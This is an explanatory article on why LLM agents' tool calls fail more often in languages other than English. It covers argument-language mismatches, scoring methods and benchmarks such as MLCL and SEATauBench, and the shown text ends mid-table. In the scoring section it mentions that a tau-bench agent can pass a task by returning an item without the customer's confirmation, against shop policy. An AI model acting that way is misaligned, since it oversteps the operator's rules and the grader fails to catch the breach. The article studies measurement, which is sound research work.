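# How LLM agents and tool use degrade when users write in languages other than English

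## How a model calls a tool, and where language enters

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, which are other pieces of software such as a weather service, a booking system or a company's order database. The model processes what a tool returns, selects the next step, and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and handle office work. People instruct agents in many languages, but developers have trained and tested most agents mainly in English.

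Agents tend to become less reliable when the request is in a language other than English. Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, gave five open models the same tool-calling tasks in English and Arabic, and found that accuracy was 5 to 10% lower on average in Arabic. The size of the loss depends heavily on the language, the model and the method of measurement. The loss can also arise at several points, and telling them apart requires following a single tool call from the request to the answer.

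### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI's guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives values for its parameters. The application runs the function. It then sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. Because the model only writes the call and another program has to be able to use it, the language of a single word in the call can matter.

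Each tool comes with a schema that gives its name, purpose, parameters and the values they allow. OpenAI's example is a tool named `get_weather` with two parameters. `location` is free text, described as a city and country, with "Bogotá, Colombia" as an example. `units` must be either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. Apart from the place name, the schema is in English.

Now suppose that three people want to know the weather in Paris.

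- English: What is the weather in Paris today?
- Hindi: आज पेरिस में मौसम कैसा है?
- Igbo: Kedu ka ihu igwe dị na Paris taa?

All three requests should lead to the same call:

`get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")`

A model that copies the city from the Hindi request produces this instead:

`get_weather(location="पेरिस, फ़्रांस", units="celsius")`

The model has chosen the right tool and the right city, but whether the call works depends on the program that receives it. Sample code in OpenAI's guide returns 18 degrees for "Bogotá, Colombia", 15 for "Paris, France" and 20 for any other string. The code is only a stand-in for a real weather service, but it illustrates the danger. The city's Hindi spelling gets 20 degrees and no error, so the user reads a wrong temperature in fluent Hindi. A service that recognises place names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, would return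 the right temperature. A stricter service would return an error, which is arguably better than a wrong number because the agent can try again. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to outside tools, recommends passing such errors back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry.

Checking the call against the schema would not have caught the mistake. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a strict mode in which a tool's inputs always follow its schema. Strict mode would prevent a Hindi word for Celsius, since `units` allows only two values, but it would still accept पेरिस, फ़्रांस because `location` can be any string.

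In the Igbo request, copying the name would do no harm, because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet and its speakers can write Paris as English speakers do. Misreading the request is the likelier problem. *Ihu igwe*, the Igbo for weather, literally means something like "face of the sky", and a model trained on little Igbo may choose the wrong tool, or none.

### The places where language can vary

Every tool call involves five things that can each be in a different language: the system prompt, the request, the tool schema, the data behind the tool, and the reply.

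The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Even if the developer writes them in Hindi, Anthropic's interface adds an English introduction to the tools, and then the tool definitions, before the developer's text. OpenAI also inserts the definitions into the system message. If the definitions are in English, a Hindi conversation therefore contains both languages before the user's first message.

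Researchers usually translate the request but not the tools. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared seven multilingual tests for agents, including their own 23-language benchmark, *BabelArena*. All seven translate requests, but only *BabelArena* and *SEATauBench* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, also translate tool descriptions. A study that translates only the request cannot show whether a Hindi speaker would do better with tools described in Hindi. Kubrak and colleagues varied the language of the system prompt, the request and the function descriptions independently, so they could compare all eight combinations of English and Arabic.

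Language also enters through the data. A shop's database may hold its product names in English, in Hindi or in both. The agent searches it with words from the request, then copies words from the results into later calls, so a product name has to match wherever it occurs. When Kuang and colleagues traced the text a benchmark uses as it runs, they had to include policies, databases, tool results, simulated-user instructions, and the prompts and constants of the grading software.

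The user sees the reply and expects it in their own language, even if everything the agent has just read is in English. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varies the language of the response separately from those of the instruction and the content, covering all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese.

### Why the interface usually stays in English

Part of the reason is that Anthropic accepts only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a tool's name, and the Model Context Protocol recommends nearly the same set. A developer who follows these rules cannot name a tool in Devanagari, but can write its description and argument values in any script.

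Maintenance is probably the larger reason. One program can serve users of every language as long as its internal vocabulary stays fixed. If someone translates a status code or a parameter name, all the code that refers to it has to change too. When Kuang and colleagues translated existing benchmarks, they left tool names, argument names, identifiers and dates unchanged so that the software would still run. They translated ordinary prose freely but used one fixed translation for each city and product. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites in five languages for agents to use, and they also kept usernames, coupon codes, booking references and brand names unchanged.

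Training data is another reason for developers to leave tools in English. According to *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025), the vast majority of tool-calling datasets are in English, so a translated schema is less like the examples models were trained on.

English argument values are a convention that not every tool follows. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the MLCL benchmark, assumes an English interface throughout, but describes this as a common design choice and does not argue for it. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) covers the opposite arrangement, in which argument values should be in the user's language. It therefore defines a mismatch as a value in a different language from the reference value, whichever language that is. For example, someone who dictates a text message to her mother in Hindi does not want it to arrive in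 English. Whether a model should copy the user's words therefore depends on the tool, and can differ within a single call, which may need the contact's identifier in one language and the message in another.

### Scoring a single call by exact match

Much of the research on single calls builds on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which combines functions and requests from experts with others that users contributed. A test item has a request, one or more tool schemas and an accepted answer. In one item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test for other evaluation software, the user asks for the chance of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The accepted answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

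To score a call without running it, BFCL's software parses it into a syntax tree, which separates the function from its parameters and their values, and compares the tree with the accepted answer. This is more tolerant than comparing the two as strings. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the order of the arguments and the formatting may differ, but each value must have the correct type, such as number or text.

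The values have to match too, so the language of the request can determine the score. The dice item needs only numbers, which translation leaves mostly unchanged, so a model that fails it in Hindi has probably misinterpreted the question. The weather item needs a place name, and exact-match scoring marks पेरिस, फ़्रांस wrong even if the real service would have accepted it. It would also mark "Paris" wrong if "Paris, France" were the only accepted answer. Luo and colleagues concede that the method penalises harmless variation, but defend it because it shows whether a call can run without further help from the system. That defence is fair when the tool accepts only one spelling, but exact match overstates the harm to the user when the tool accepts others.

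### Scoring the final state after many steps

A task such as changing a flight takes many calls and a conversation, and there is no single correct sequence, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores the outcome. The agent works for a shop or an airline. It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. At the end, a program compares the database with its correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

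In one of the tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and must mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any information along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. BFCL has since added tasks of this type. According to *LoopTool* (2025), the third version of BFCL compares the state of the system after each turn of a conversation.

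Unlike exact match, final-state scoring doesn't penalize an agent that searches an English catalogue with a Hindi word, finds nothing and tries again in English. But an agent fails if it writes a Hindi address into a record that should hold an English one, even if the address is otherwise sensible. The weather request changes no database, so only the reply can be checked. A Hindi reply may give the temperature as १५, which is 15 in Devanagari digits, and a program that searches for the characters "15" will reject it. Monjur and colleagues convert numerals to a common form before they compare answers.

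### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in all k. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent needs to succeed consistently.

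In practice researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate both measures from every possible choice of k runs. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the formulas for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Take an invented agent with two tasks and four runs of each, in English and in Hindi:

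| Language | Task A | Task B | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 92% |
| Hindi | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Four runs of a task form six possible pairs. For task B in English, both runs succeed in one pair, and at least one run succeeds in five. Task A in English always succeeds, so averaging the two tasks gives 58% on pass^2 (both runs succeed) and 92% on pass@2 (at least one succeeds). In Hindi, for each task, both runs succeed in three of the six pairs and at least one succeeds in all six, which gives 50% and 100%. The cross-lingual gap, meaning the English score minus the score in the other language, is therefore zero on single runs, about 8 percentage points on pass^2, where Hindi does worse, and about −8 on pass@2, where Hindi does better.

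Real scores vary much more than this. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single run, but only about 25% on all eight runs. (If every task had a 61% chance of success on each run, only about 2% would have been solved all eight times, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.) *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, where scores spanned 44 points when all five runs had to succeed and 7 points when one success was enough. A study that reports only pass@k could easily miss that an agent is less consistent in one language than in another.

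### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, regardless of how many people speak it. Researchers have no agreed threshold for the term. Hindi, for example, has been classified as high-, medium- and low-resource. Luo and colleagues group it in places with Chinese as a high-resource language, and reserve "low-resource" for Igbo. Kuang and colleagues put it in their medium group with Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, while their low group includes Tamil, Telugu, Khmer and Lao. Monjur and colleagues classify Hindi as low-resource, along with Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. Classifications of other languages differ too. *SEATauBench* applies "low-resource" to Southeast Asian languages in its title, and its tests include Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which BabelArena ranks as medium.

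An average loss for "low-resource languages" therefore includes Hindi in one study but not in another, so the two averages can't be compared without checking which languages each one covers. Studies can also differ in which resource they mean. When Luo and colleagues call Igbo low-resource, they mean that little tool-calling data is in Igbo, not that little Igbo text exists in general. By that standard, a language with an enormous written record could still count as low-resource, and most languages probably would, because so much tool-calling data is in English.

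## Arguments in the wrong language: fully and partially translated requests

An argument language mismatch occurs when a tool expects English and the model gives it a value in the user's language, as in the Hindi weather call. Luo and colleagues (ACL 2026) designed the MLCL benchmark to separate this error from misunderstanding. They kept the tools in English and changed only the request, so a difference in scores between languages must come from the wording of the request or from chance.

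### Three versions of each request

The tasks come from the fourth version of BFCL, from a subset named "multiple" because each task offers the model several tools. There are two to four per task, according to *Brief Is Better* (2026), which uses the same subset. The model receives one request and has to pick a tool and fill in its parameters. Luo and colleagues avoided conversations and live services because either could cause additional failures.

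The researchers chose Chinese as a high-resource language with a logographic script, Hindi for its richer word forms and freer word order, and Igbo because it has little tool-calling data. GPT-5 translated the requests, and members of the research group who speak the languages checked the translations.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, quote a BFCL request about the weather in Miami that shows how the versions differ. Its two Hindi versions might read as follows:

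- Untranslated: What is the humidity level in Miami, Florida in the upcoming 7 days?
- Partially translated: अगले 7 दिनों में Miami, Florida में नमी का स्तर क्या रहेगा?
- Fully translated: अगले 7 दिनों में मियामी, फ़्लोरिडा में नमी का स्तर क्या रहेगा?

In the partially translated version, the words that must become argument values stay in English. To produce it, Luo and colleagues took these values from the accepted call and gave them to GPT-5 as a list of keywords to leave in English. In the fully translated version, GPT-5 translated everything. The accepted call is the same for all three versions.

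Luo and colleagues tested 13 models: three sizes of GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, five Qwen 3 models from Alibaba and two Granite 4 models from IBM. They did not instruct the models to write values in English in any of the three conditions. They added that instruction only in a separate test of remedies, where it reduced mismatches but did not eliminate them. In the main experiment, the models therefore had to infer the rule from the English tool descriptions, and a human programmer who saw only those descriptions might also have guessed wrong.

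### The error categories

BFCL marks each call right or wrong. Luo and colleagues sort the wrong calls into eight categories, ordered from most to least severe. The table applies these categories to the Hindi request about Miami, for which the accepted values of `location` are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The last example is from Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, and the others are invented.

| Category | Example |
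|---|---|
| Syntax error | The call lacks its closing bracket, so software cannot parse it |
| Function-level error | The call has no `location`, or names a function that does not exist |
| Language mismatch, wrong value | `location="दिल्ली"` (Delhi) |
| Language mismatch, relevant but incorrect | `location="अमेरिका"` (America) |
| Language mismatch, same meaning | `location="मियामी"` (Miami) |
| Wrong value | `location="Delhi"` |
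| Relevant but incorrect | `location="United States"` |
| Same meaning, different form | `location="Miami, FL"` |

The error categories are more useful than their severity ranking. A correct city in Hindi ranks as a more severe error than a wrong city in English, on the grounds that the call with the Hindi name cannot run. But the call for Delhi, the wrong city, returns a plausible humidity figure, which usually does more harm than an error message.

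The appendix also defines mismatched values with the "same meaning" in nearly the same words as "relevant but incorrect" ones, as values that do not precisely match what the user meant. This looks like a copying mistake, since the label and the main text both treat "same meaning" values as correct, but the paper's central finding depends on the "same meaning" category. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they decided whether two values meant the same thing, which is easy for मियामी and Miami but harder for a type of bed or a style of painting.

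### Results in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo

Full translation substantially increased failures in all three languages, and language mismatches accounted for most of the increase. Models often copied words from the request straight into the tool call. In most of these cases the value was correct apart from its language, so the model had interpreted the request correctly and chosen the right tool.

Luo and colleagues chart their results without giving error rates in the text, so the size of the effect is less clear than the pattern. Kubrak and colleagues used the same kind of scoring and measured a drop of 5 to 10% in Arabic, but that figure is an average over 14 types of task. In one type, no tool is suitable and the model should call nothing, so the language of the arguments can't matter. The loss on tasks like MLCL's could well be larger.

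*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* tests the reverse arrangement, in which values should match the user's language. Amazon researchers translated BFCL tasks into four European languages and tested Qwen2.5-14B, an earlier Qwen model, before giving it any extra training. On two sets of test requests, the model chose the right tool and supplied every required argument 91% and 95% of the time, but it met both conditions and wrote the values in the right language only 52% and 46% of the time. These figures exaggerate how common the error is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that had a translated value or on which a baseline model had already made the mistake, about 16% of the data. Still, as with MLCL, the choice of tool was nearly always correct but the language was often wrong.

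The model there made the opposite mistake, however, and translated arguments it should have copied. When a user asked in Spanish for a flight to Paris tomorrow, it wrote `book_flight(destination="Paris", date="tomorrow")`, and the benchmark marked the call wrong because it expected "París" and "mañana". A tool that expects English would have accepted the call. Nobody had told the models which language the tools expected. The two studies tested different models, but together they suggest that models often fail to work this out for themselves, which is a more likely explanation than a fixed habit of copying.

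Mismatches in MLCL were most common in Chinese, less common in Hindi and rare in Igbo. Igbo requests more often failed because models misread what the user wanted or matched the user's words to the wrong parameter or value. Luo and colleagues suggest that models readily reuse words from languages they know well but avoid doing so with languages they know poorly. Limited training data in Igbo may explain both the rare mismatches and the more frequent misreadings.

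At least two other things could make mismatches rare in Igbo. First, Igbo and English share the Latin alphabet, so copying a name from an Igbo request is harmless. If many of the values are names, Igbo offers fewer opportunities for the error. Second, a call has to be mostly right before it can contain a correct value in the wrong language. If a model misunderstands an Igbo request and picks the wrong tool or the wrong city, the failure falls into another category. The low count for Igbo therefore doesn't show that models handle Igbo arguments better.

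### What partial translation isolates

Partial translation removed most of the mismatches. Several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, made fewer errors on partially translated requests than on fully translated ones, and in some cases did as well as in English or better. Luo and colleagues conclude that many models interpret non-English requests about as reliably as English ones once the argument values are no longer a problem.

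Writing E for the error rate, the comparison splits the total loss in two:

E(full) − E(English) = [E(partial) − E(English)] + [E(full) − E(partial)]

The first bracket is the loss from translating everything in the sentence except the argument words. The second is the additional loss from translating those words too. If the first is close to zero and the second is large, as Luo and colleagues report for several models, nearly all the loss comes from translating the few argument words. The design is neat because the tools, the task and the accepted answer stay the same throughout.

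It is less clear what each bracket measures. In some cases a model did better on partially translated requests than on English ones. The first bracket is then negative, which would mean that a request becomes easier when most of it is in Chinese. Something else must be helping the model, and the most obvious candidate is the words left in English. They are exactly the values that the accepted answer needs, and their script makes them stand out in a Chinese or Hindi sentence. A model that barely understood the sentence could pick out "Miami, Florida" and look for a parameter that accepts a place. In the English request, the script doesn't set these words apart.

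GPT-5's translations may have strengthened the hint, because its list of keywords came from the accepted answer rather than the user's wording. Where the two differed slightly, GPT-5 could have put the accepted spelling into the translated request. A model could then pass by copying from the translation, even if copying from the English request would fail. Luo and colleagues checked that the keywords had stayed in English, but this would not show whether a request had become easier.

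Chance may account for some of the reversals too. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used 200 BFCL tasks with an average of 2.7 tools each, which seems to be the same subset, and the nine models they tested scored between 90.5% and 97.5% on the original English requests. With 200 tasks and a score around 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a model that scores one or two points higher in partial Chinese than in English has not clearly done better.

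The second bracket has problems too, because it includes more than careless copying. A model may leave a value such as 迈阿密 in Chinese because it can't translate it to "Miami". Full translation can also destroy information. Luo and colleagues give the example of a queen-size bed, which has no exact equivalent in many languages. Their checkers accepted a translation that meant "a large bed", which could also mean king-size, but the scoring failed any model that did not answer with the original term. They don't report how many requests lost information this way, but they list such losses, along with the tool's conventions, as a major cause of the errors in Chinese and Hindi.

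Partially translated requests can still cause some mismatches. When the accepted value was only the "A" in "Company A", GPT-5 kept "A" and translated "Company", so a model that passes on the whole name mixes two languages.

Other versions of the requests could test the hint directly. One would be the English request with its argument words in quotation marks, which marks the answer without changing the language. If models also improve on that version, the hint explains why partial translation can beat English. Another would be a Hindi request that also leaves several irrelevant words in English, so that the script no longer shows which words are the arguments. Hindi speakers often mix English words into their sentences, but their choice of words doesn't depend on which answer the tool accepts.

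However, the error categories support the finding about mismatches without relying on partial translation. If a model answers a Chinese request with the right city in Chinese, it has understood at least that part of the request. So there is fairly good evidence that many failures in Chinese and Hindi are failures of form, but much weaker evidence that models understand these languages as well as English, because that evidence comes from requests that may have revealed the answer.

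### Paraphrases and synonyms

Luo and colleagues also reworded the requests without changing the language, to see whether small changes in phrasing cause failures too. GPT-5 paraphrased each request with instructions to keep its meaning, numbers and names. In a second version, it replaced individual words with synonyms where it could. The example in its prompt changes "find the dimensions and properties" of a triangle to "discover the measurements and characteristics".

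Both kinds of rewording substantially increased failures on English requests but made little difference on fully translated ones. The effect on partially translated requests was in between, partly because nothing protected the English keywords during the rewording. GPT-5 sometimes replaced them with Chinese or Hindi words, which brought the mismatch back.

A call that has already failed because its value is in Chinese cannot fail again because of a synonym, so the result doesn't show that models are less sensitive to wording in Chinese than in English. Suppose that rewording spoils the value in 15 of every 100 calls. If all 100 would otherwise have passed, the score falls by 15 points. If 40 were already failing, and rewording affects passing and failing calls at the same rate, the score falls by only 9.

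The English result reflects the scoring more than the models. If a request for an apartment becomes a request for a flat, but only "apartment" is accepted, a model that repeats the user's word fails. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had already found this effect in an English-only study. They had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase their 200 requests, and one of the two researchers checked 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning. Scores fell by 8 to 19%. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, went from 97.5% to 85%. Between 70 and 90% of the errors were in argument values. When a paraphrase changed "Miami, Florida" to "Miami,FL", models wrote "Miami, FL" in the call. The list of accepted values included "FL" but not "Miami, FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of these failures to the scoring.

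This complicates any study that translates BFCL requests and scores them by exact match. Rewording requests in English lowered these models' scores at least as much as switching to Arabic lowered the scores of the models that Kubrak and colleagues tested. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and tasks differ. But translation is itself a kind of rewording, so some of the apparent cross-lingual gap would probably also appear if an English speaker phrased the request differently. Even a model that converts every value back into English can fail exact match by returning "large bed" or "Miami, FL", and Luo and colleagues saw new errors of this sort when they tried translation as a remedy.

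### Larger models

Larger models did not reliably do better. In the GPT-5 family, the full model was only slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. All three seldom misunderstood a fully translated request, and most of their failures were language mismatches. A larger model therefore had little to improve except its guess about which language the tool required.

Size helped more in the Llama 3.1 family. The 70B model (70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) made fewer syntax errors than the 8B model, was more likely to write values in English unprompted, and followed the instruction to do so more often. Unlike GPT-5, both Llama models also got the meaning of many fully translated requests wrong, so the conclusion that language understanding is mostly intact does not apply to them.

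In one exception, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than the 8B model on partially translated requests, because it wrote only whole numbers where the accepted answers had decimals. Luo and colleagues ruled out a fault in their software, since the 8B model ran through the same code without trouble, but did not explain the behaviour. It has no obvious connection with language, but it raises the error rate in one of the conditions used to measure the effect of language.

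The Qwen 3 models frequently kept values in the user's language, and larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse than Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B was only a little better than Qwen3-32B, although it did best of the family on Igbo. Both "A3B" models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Luo and colleagues suggest that the active part may lack either the language skills or the tool-calling skills that a request needs. A simpler explanation is that "A3B" means about 3 billion active parameters, so these models do less computation per word than Qwen3-14B. On that view, the 80B model did rather well. Its result on Igbo would also make sense, because parameters that are inactive for most text can still store knowledge of a rare language and be used when a request needs it.

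The larger Granite 4 model did worse on Chinese and better on Igbo than the smaller one. Luo and colleagues relate this to tool-calling patterns fixed in training, which make the models less responsive to instructions. That might explain why the instruction to write values in English helped little, but not why size had opposite effects in the two languages.

Size had a more consistent effect in the Amazon study, where the argument values had to be in the user's language. Without extra training, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, none of which is a mixture of experts, got the tool, the arguments and the language right on 42%, 46% and 60% of the requests in one test set. Together with the Llama result, this suggests that among models of the same design, larger ones are somewhat better at recognising what a tool requires. However, two families are not much evidence, and the GPT-5 results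 show that the advantage can be very small.

### Whether a real tool would accept the value

Luo and colleagues call mismatched values non-executable, but they compared each call with an accepted answer instead of running it, so they never saw a tool reject मियामी (Miami). The main objection to their result is that many real tools would accept it.

A free-text place search that recognises Devanagari is one example. There, exact match records a failure that the user never experiences.

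When a parameter accepts only a fixed list of values, as `units` does, a Hindi word is certain to fail and rightly counts as an error. But this is also the easiest mismatch to avoid, because the model can copy an allowed value from the schema and strict mode rules out any other. The Amazon researchers followed the same distinction in their data, translating values that users would express in their own words, such as food items, and leaving formats that the tool enforces unchanged.

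Exact match is most justified for a third kind of parameter, which accepts any text but is compared literally with stored records. For example, if an English grocery catalogue lists "gluten-free bread", a model that searches it for the Spanish "pan sin gluten" finds nothing. Strict mode cannot prevent this failure.

The Amazon researchers chose BFCL partly because so many of its values are free text. Most of the mismatches in MLCL therefore probably involve values like the city or the bread rather than the temperature unit. A tool's description doesn't always specify how the software behind it would handle such values.

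Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest scoring values by their meaning instead of their exact form. That would accept "Miami, FL", but it could also accept "pan sin gluten" for the English catalogue and so hide the error that MLCL is meant to find. The Amazon researchers avoid both problems by accounting for meaning in their overall score and measuring the language of the values separately.

MLCL's own categories offer another way to handle the objection. A tool that accepts any spelling in any language would accept the values in the two "same meaning" categories, while a completely literal tool would reject them. The failure rate that users experience should lie between these extremes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of 100 requests fail in each language, and that only the form of the value is wrong in 30 of the Chinese failures and 5 of the Igbo ones. With tolerant tools, the Chinese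 speaker would have 10 failures left and the Igbo speaker 35. The real numbers will differ, but the direction follows from what Luo and colleagues found. Exact match overstates the harm most in Chinese, where mismatches are most common, and least in Igbo, where models more often misunderstand the request. More tolerant tools would therefore help Chinese speakers a good deal and Igbo speakers very little.

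Luo and colleagues limit their conclusions to single requests, the three languages they chose and the models they tested, which all came out in 2024 or 2025. Because MLCL tests single requests, it treats the first call as final. An agent in real use can try the English name after an error or an empty result, so a mismatch may matter less in practice.

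## Which part of the prompt matters: request, tool descriptions or surroundings

Luo and colleagues changed only the language of the request. Other researchers change the language of one part of the prompt and hold the rest constant to find out which part causes the loss. Two such studies disagree about the request. In *SEATauBench*, translating the conversation barely lowers performance, whereas Kubrak and colleagues found that an Arabic request lowered it more than any other change they made.

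### Four settings, from English to fully translated

*SEATauBench* adapts τ²-Bench, which keeps τ-bench's final-state scoring and adds a phone company setting to the original shop and airline settings. It has 278 tasks, each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agents are GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, with three runs per task.

| Setting | What is in the other language | Mean success on one run | Reliability (ρ³) |
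|---|---|---|---|
| English | Nothing | 62% | 0.66 |
| Dialogue | The conversation with the customer | 61% | 0.64 |
| Tool schemas | Tool descriptions, allowed values and examples | 55% | 0.60 |
| Everything | Dialogue, schemas, policies, task descriptions and database | 51% | 0.62 |

In the last two settings, function names stay as they were, and software converts translated values back to English before a tool runs.

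Translating the schemas barely affected the two agents in the 55% average, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, which average 55.5% in English. The other rows also include Kimi-K2.5, the strongest agent, with a mean of 75% in English against 66% for GPT-5-mini and 45% for Qwen3-235B. Its absence accounts for nearly all of the apparent seven-point drop, which makes translated schemas look much more harmful than translated dialogue. The paper's appendix lists scores for Kimi-K2.5 with translated schemas, and they are near or above its English scores.

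Translating only the dialogue lowers scores by about one point, and translating only the schemas lowers them by at most about that much, but translating everything lowers them by 11. Most of the loss must come from the parts that change only in the last setting, which are the policies, task descriptions and database, or from some interaction between the parts. No setting translates the policies and database while leaving the conversation in English, so these results don't show which. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest agent in English, still fell from 75% to 61% with everything translated.

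The averages also hide large differences between services. Qwen3-235B did best in the shop when everything was in English (59%) and worst there when everything was translated (25%). When everything was translated, success was highest in Chinese (58%) and lowest in Thai (45%), with the other three languages at 51% or 52%.

### Tools described in several languages at once

A developer who assembles an agent from tools made in different countries may end up with tool descriptions in several languages. *SEATauBench* tests this with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, keeping the conversation in English. The tool descriptions are first in a mix of English and Thai, then Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese are added one at a time.

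Mean success is 68% with English descriptions and 55% across the language mixtures. Adding a second language accounts for nearly all of the drop, and adding a third, fourth or fifth makes little difference. The reliability measure drops by a similar amount, 0.11.

The 68% English average is hard to accept, though, because both agents scored below that on the same tasks in the main English runs, where they averaged 55.5%. If 55.5% is the right baseline, mixing languages caused no drop. GPT-5-mini's error counts also suggest no drop, since in the shop it missed a required action 75 times with English tools and between 58 and 73 times with the four mixtures. The plateau after the second language is probably sound, since it compares the mixtures with each other, but the 13-point drop may well come from a wrong baseline.

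### Missed actions and broken rules

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used as an LLM judge, labelled the errors in GPT-5-mini's runs by type and severity. An error is critical if it caused the task to fail or broke an important rule. The table shows critical errors in the shop, with 342 runs per language. The translated columns are averages over the five languages.

| Critical error | English | Dialogue | Tool schemas | Everything |
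|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a required action | 75 | 90 | 71 | 101 |
| Broke a guideline | 70 | 90 | 69 | 99 |
| Misinterpreted information | 34 | 35 | 33 | 71 |
| Wrong argument value | 8 | 7 | 7 | 41 |

Missed actions and broken guidelines far outnumber wrong arguments in every column. The same is true of the other two services. In English, GPT-5-mini missed 71 actions and gave 5 wrong arguments for the airline, and missed 127 actions and gave 1 wrong argument for the phone company. In MLCL, by contrast, most of the extra failures in Chinese and Hindi were argument values in the wrong language. The small number of wrong arguments here suggests that fixing the language of arguments would do little for an agent of this kind, unless its database is translated too.

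The schema column is almost the same as the English one, which fits the corrected comparison above. With translated dialogue, the agent missed more actions and broke more guidelines in the shop tasks but missed slightly fewer actions than in English in the phone company tasks, so the overall score changed little.

Wrong arguments rise fivefold only in the shop, and only when everything is translated. In the other services they never exceed seven in any language or setting. The increase occurs in all five languages, with counts from 35 to 48, whereas the rise in misinterpretations is due in large part to Thai (142, against 48 to 63 in the other languages). The increase in wrong arguments seems to come from the translated shop database, where an agent has to match products and options between a catalogue and a customer's orders. The translations of product names were sometimes inconsistent,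 which is a fault in the test rather than in the agent.

The judge is a language model, and it labelled only GPT-5-mini's runs. The simulated customers also made errors, both in English and in translation. The counts are a reasonable guide to which kinds of error are common, but a difference of about ten between two columns may not mean much.

### Reliability, and how well English predicts it

The last column of the first table divides the share of tasks an agent solves in all three runs by its success on a single run:

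ρ³ = pass^3 / pass^1

A ρ³ of 1 would mean that the agent always solves the same tasks, however few they are, so an agent can score high and still be unreliable. In the fully translated Thai shop, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 17.8% of single runs and solved 13.2% of tasks every time, which gives a ρ³ of 0.74, better than the English average.

Multiplying success by ρ³ gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks on which the agents succeed in all three runs, about 41% in English and 32% with everything translated. Most of that decline comes from lower success, since ρ³ falls only from 0.66 to 0.62. Some fall in ρ³ is also expected when success falls. If every task had the same chance p of success on each run, ρ³ would equal p² and would drop from 0.38 to 0.26. On these averages, only quality degrades sharply, although the abstract of *SEATauBench* says that both quality and robustness do. Robustness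 does fall sharply in Thai, where ρ³ is 0.55, but in Chinese ρ³ is 0.68, higher than in English.

A developer who tests only in English to save money can still rank agents fairly well by success on a single run, because English scores correlate above 0.9 with scores in each of the other languages. For reliability (ρ³), the correlation is 0.88 with Chinese but only 0.49 with Thai, so English scores account for about a quarter of the variation in Thai scores (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

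Even the high correlations need caution, because they pool agents, services and settings and so partly reflect that a strong agent is strong in any language. They also don't measure the size of the loss. If every agent scored exactly 11 points lower in Thai than in English, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer who tested only in English would overestimate every agent's Thai score by 11 points. The low figure for Thai reliability is also uncertain because three runs give only a noisy estimate of ρ³, especially where few tasks succeed. The researchers recommend Filipino as a stand-in for the other languages. It correlates with each of them at 0.91 or more for success and 0.85 or more for reliability.

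### Full translation with newer models

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates the same three services into Japanese and replaces American names, addresses and prices with Japanese ones. Experts reviewed the policies and many of the task instructions. The study does not change any one part of the prompt alone, but it covers much newer models than *SEATauBench*, and smaller ones too. The table gives the cross-lingual gap (English minus Japanese, in percentage points) on tasks that the researchers did not have to repair.

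| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.8 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
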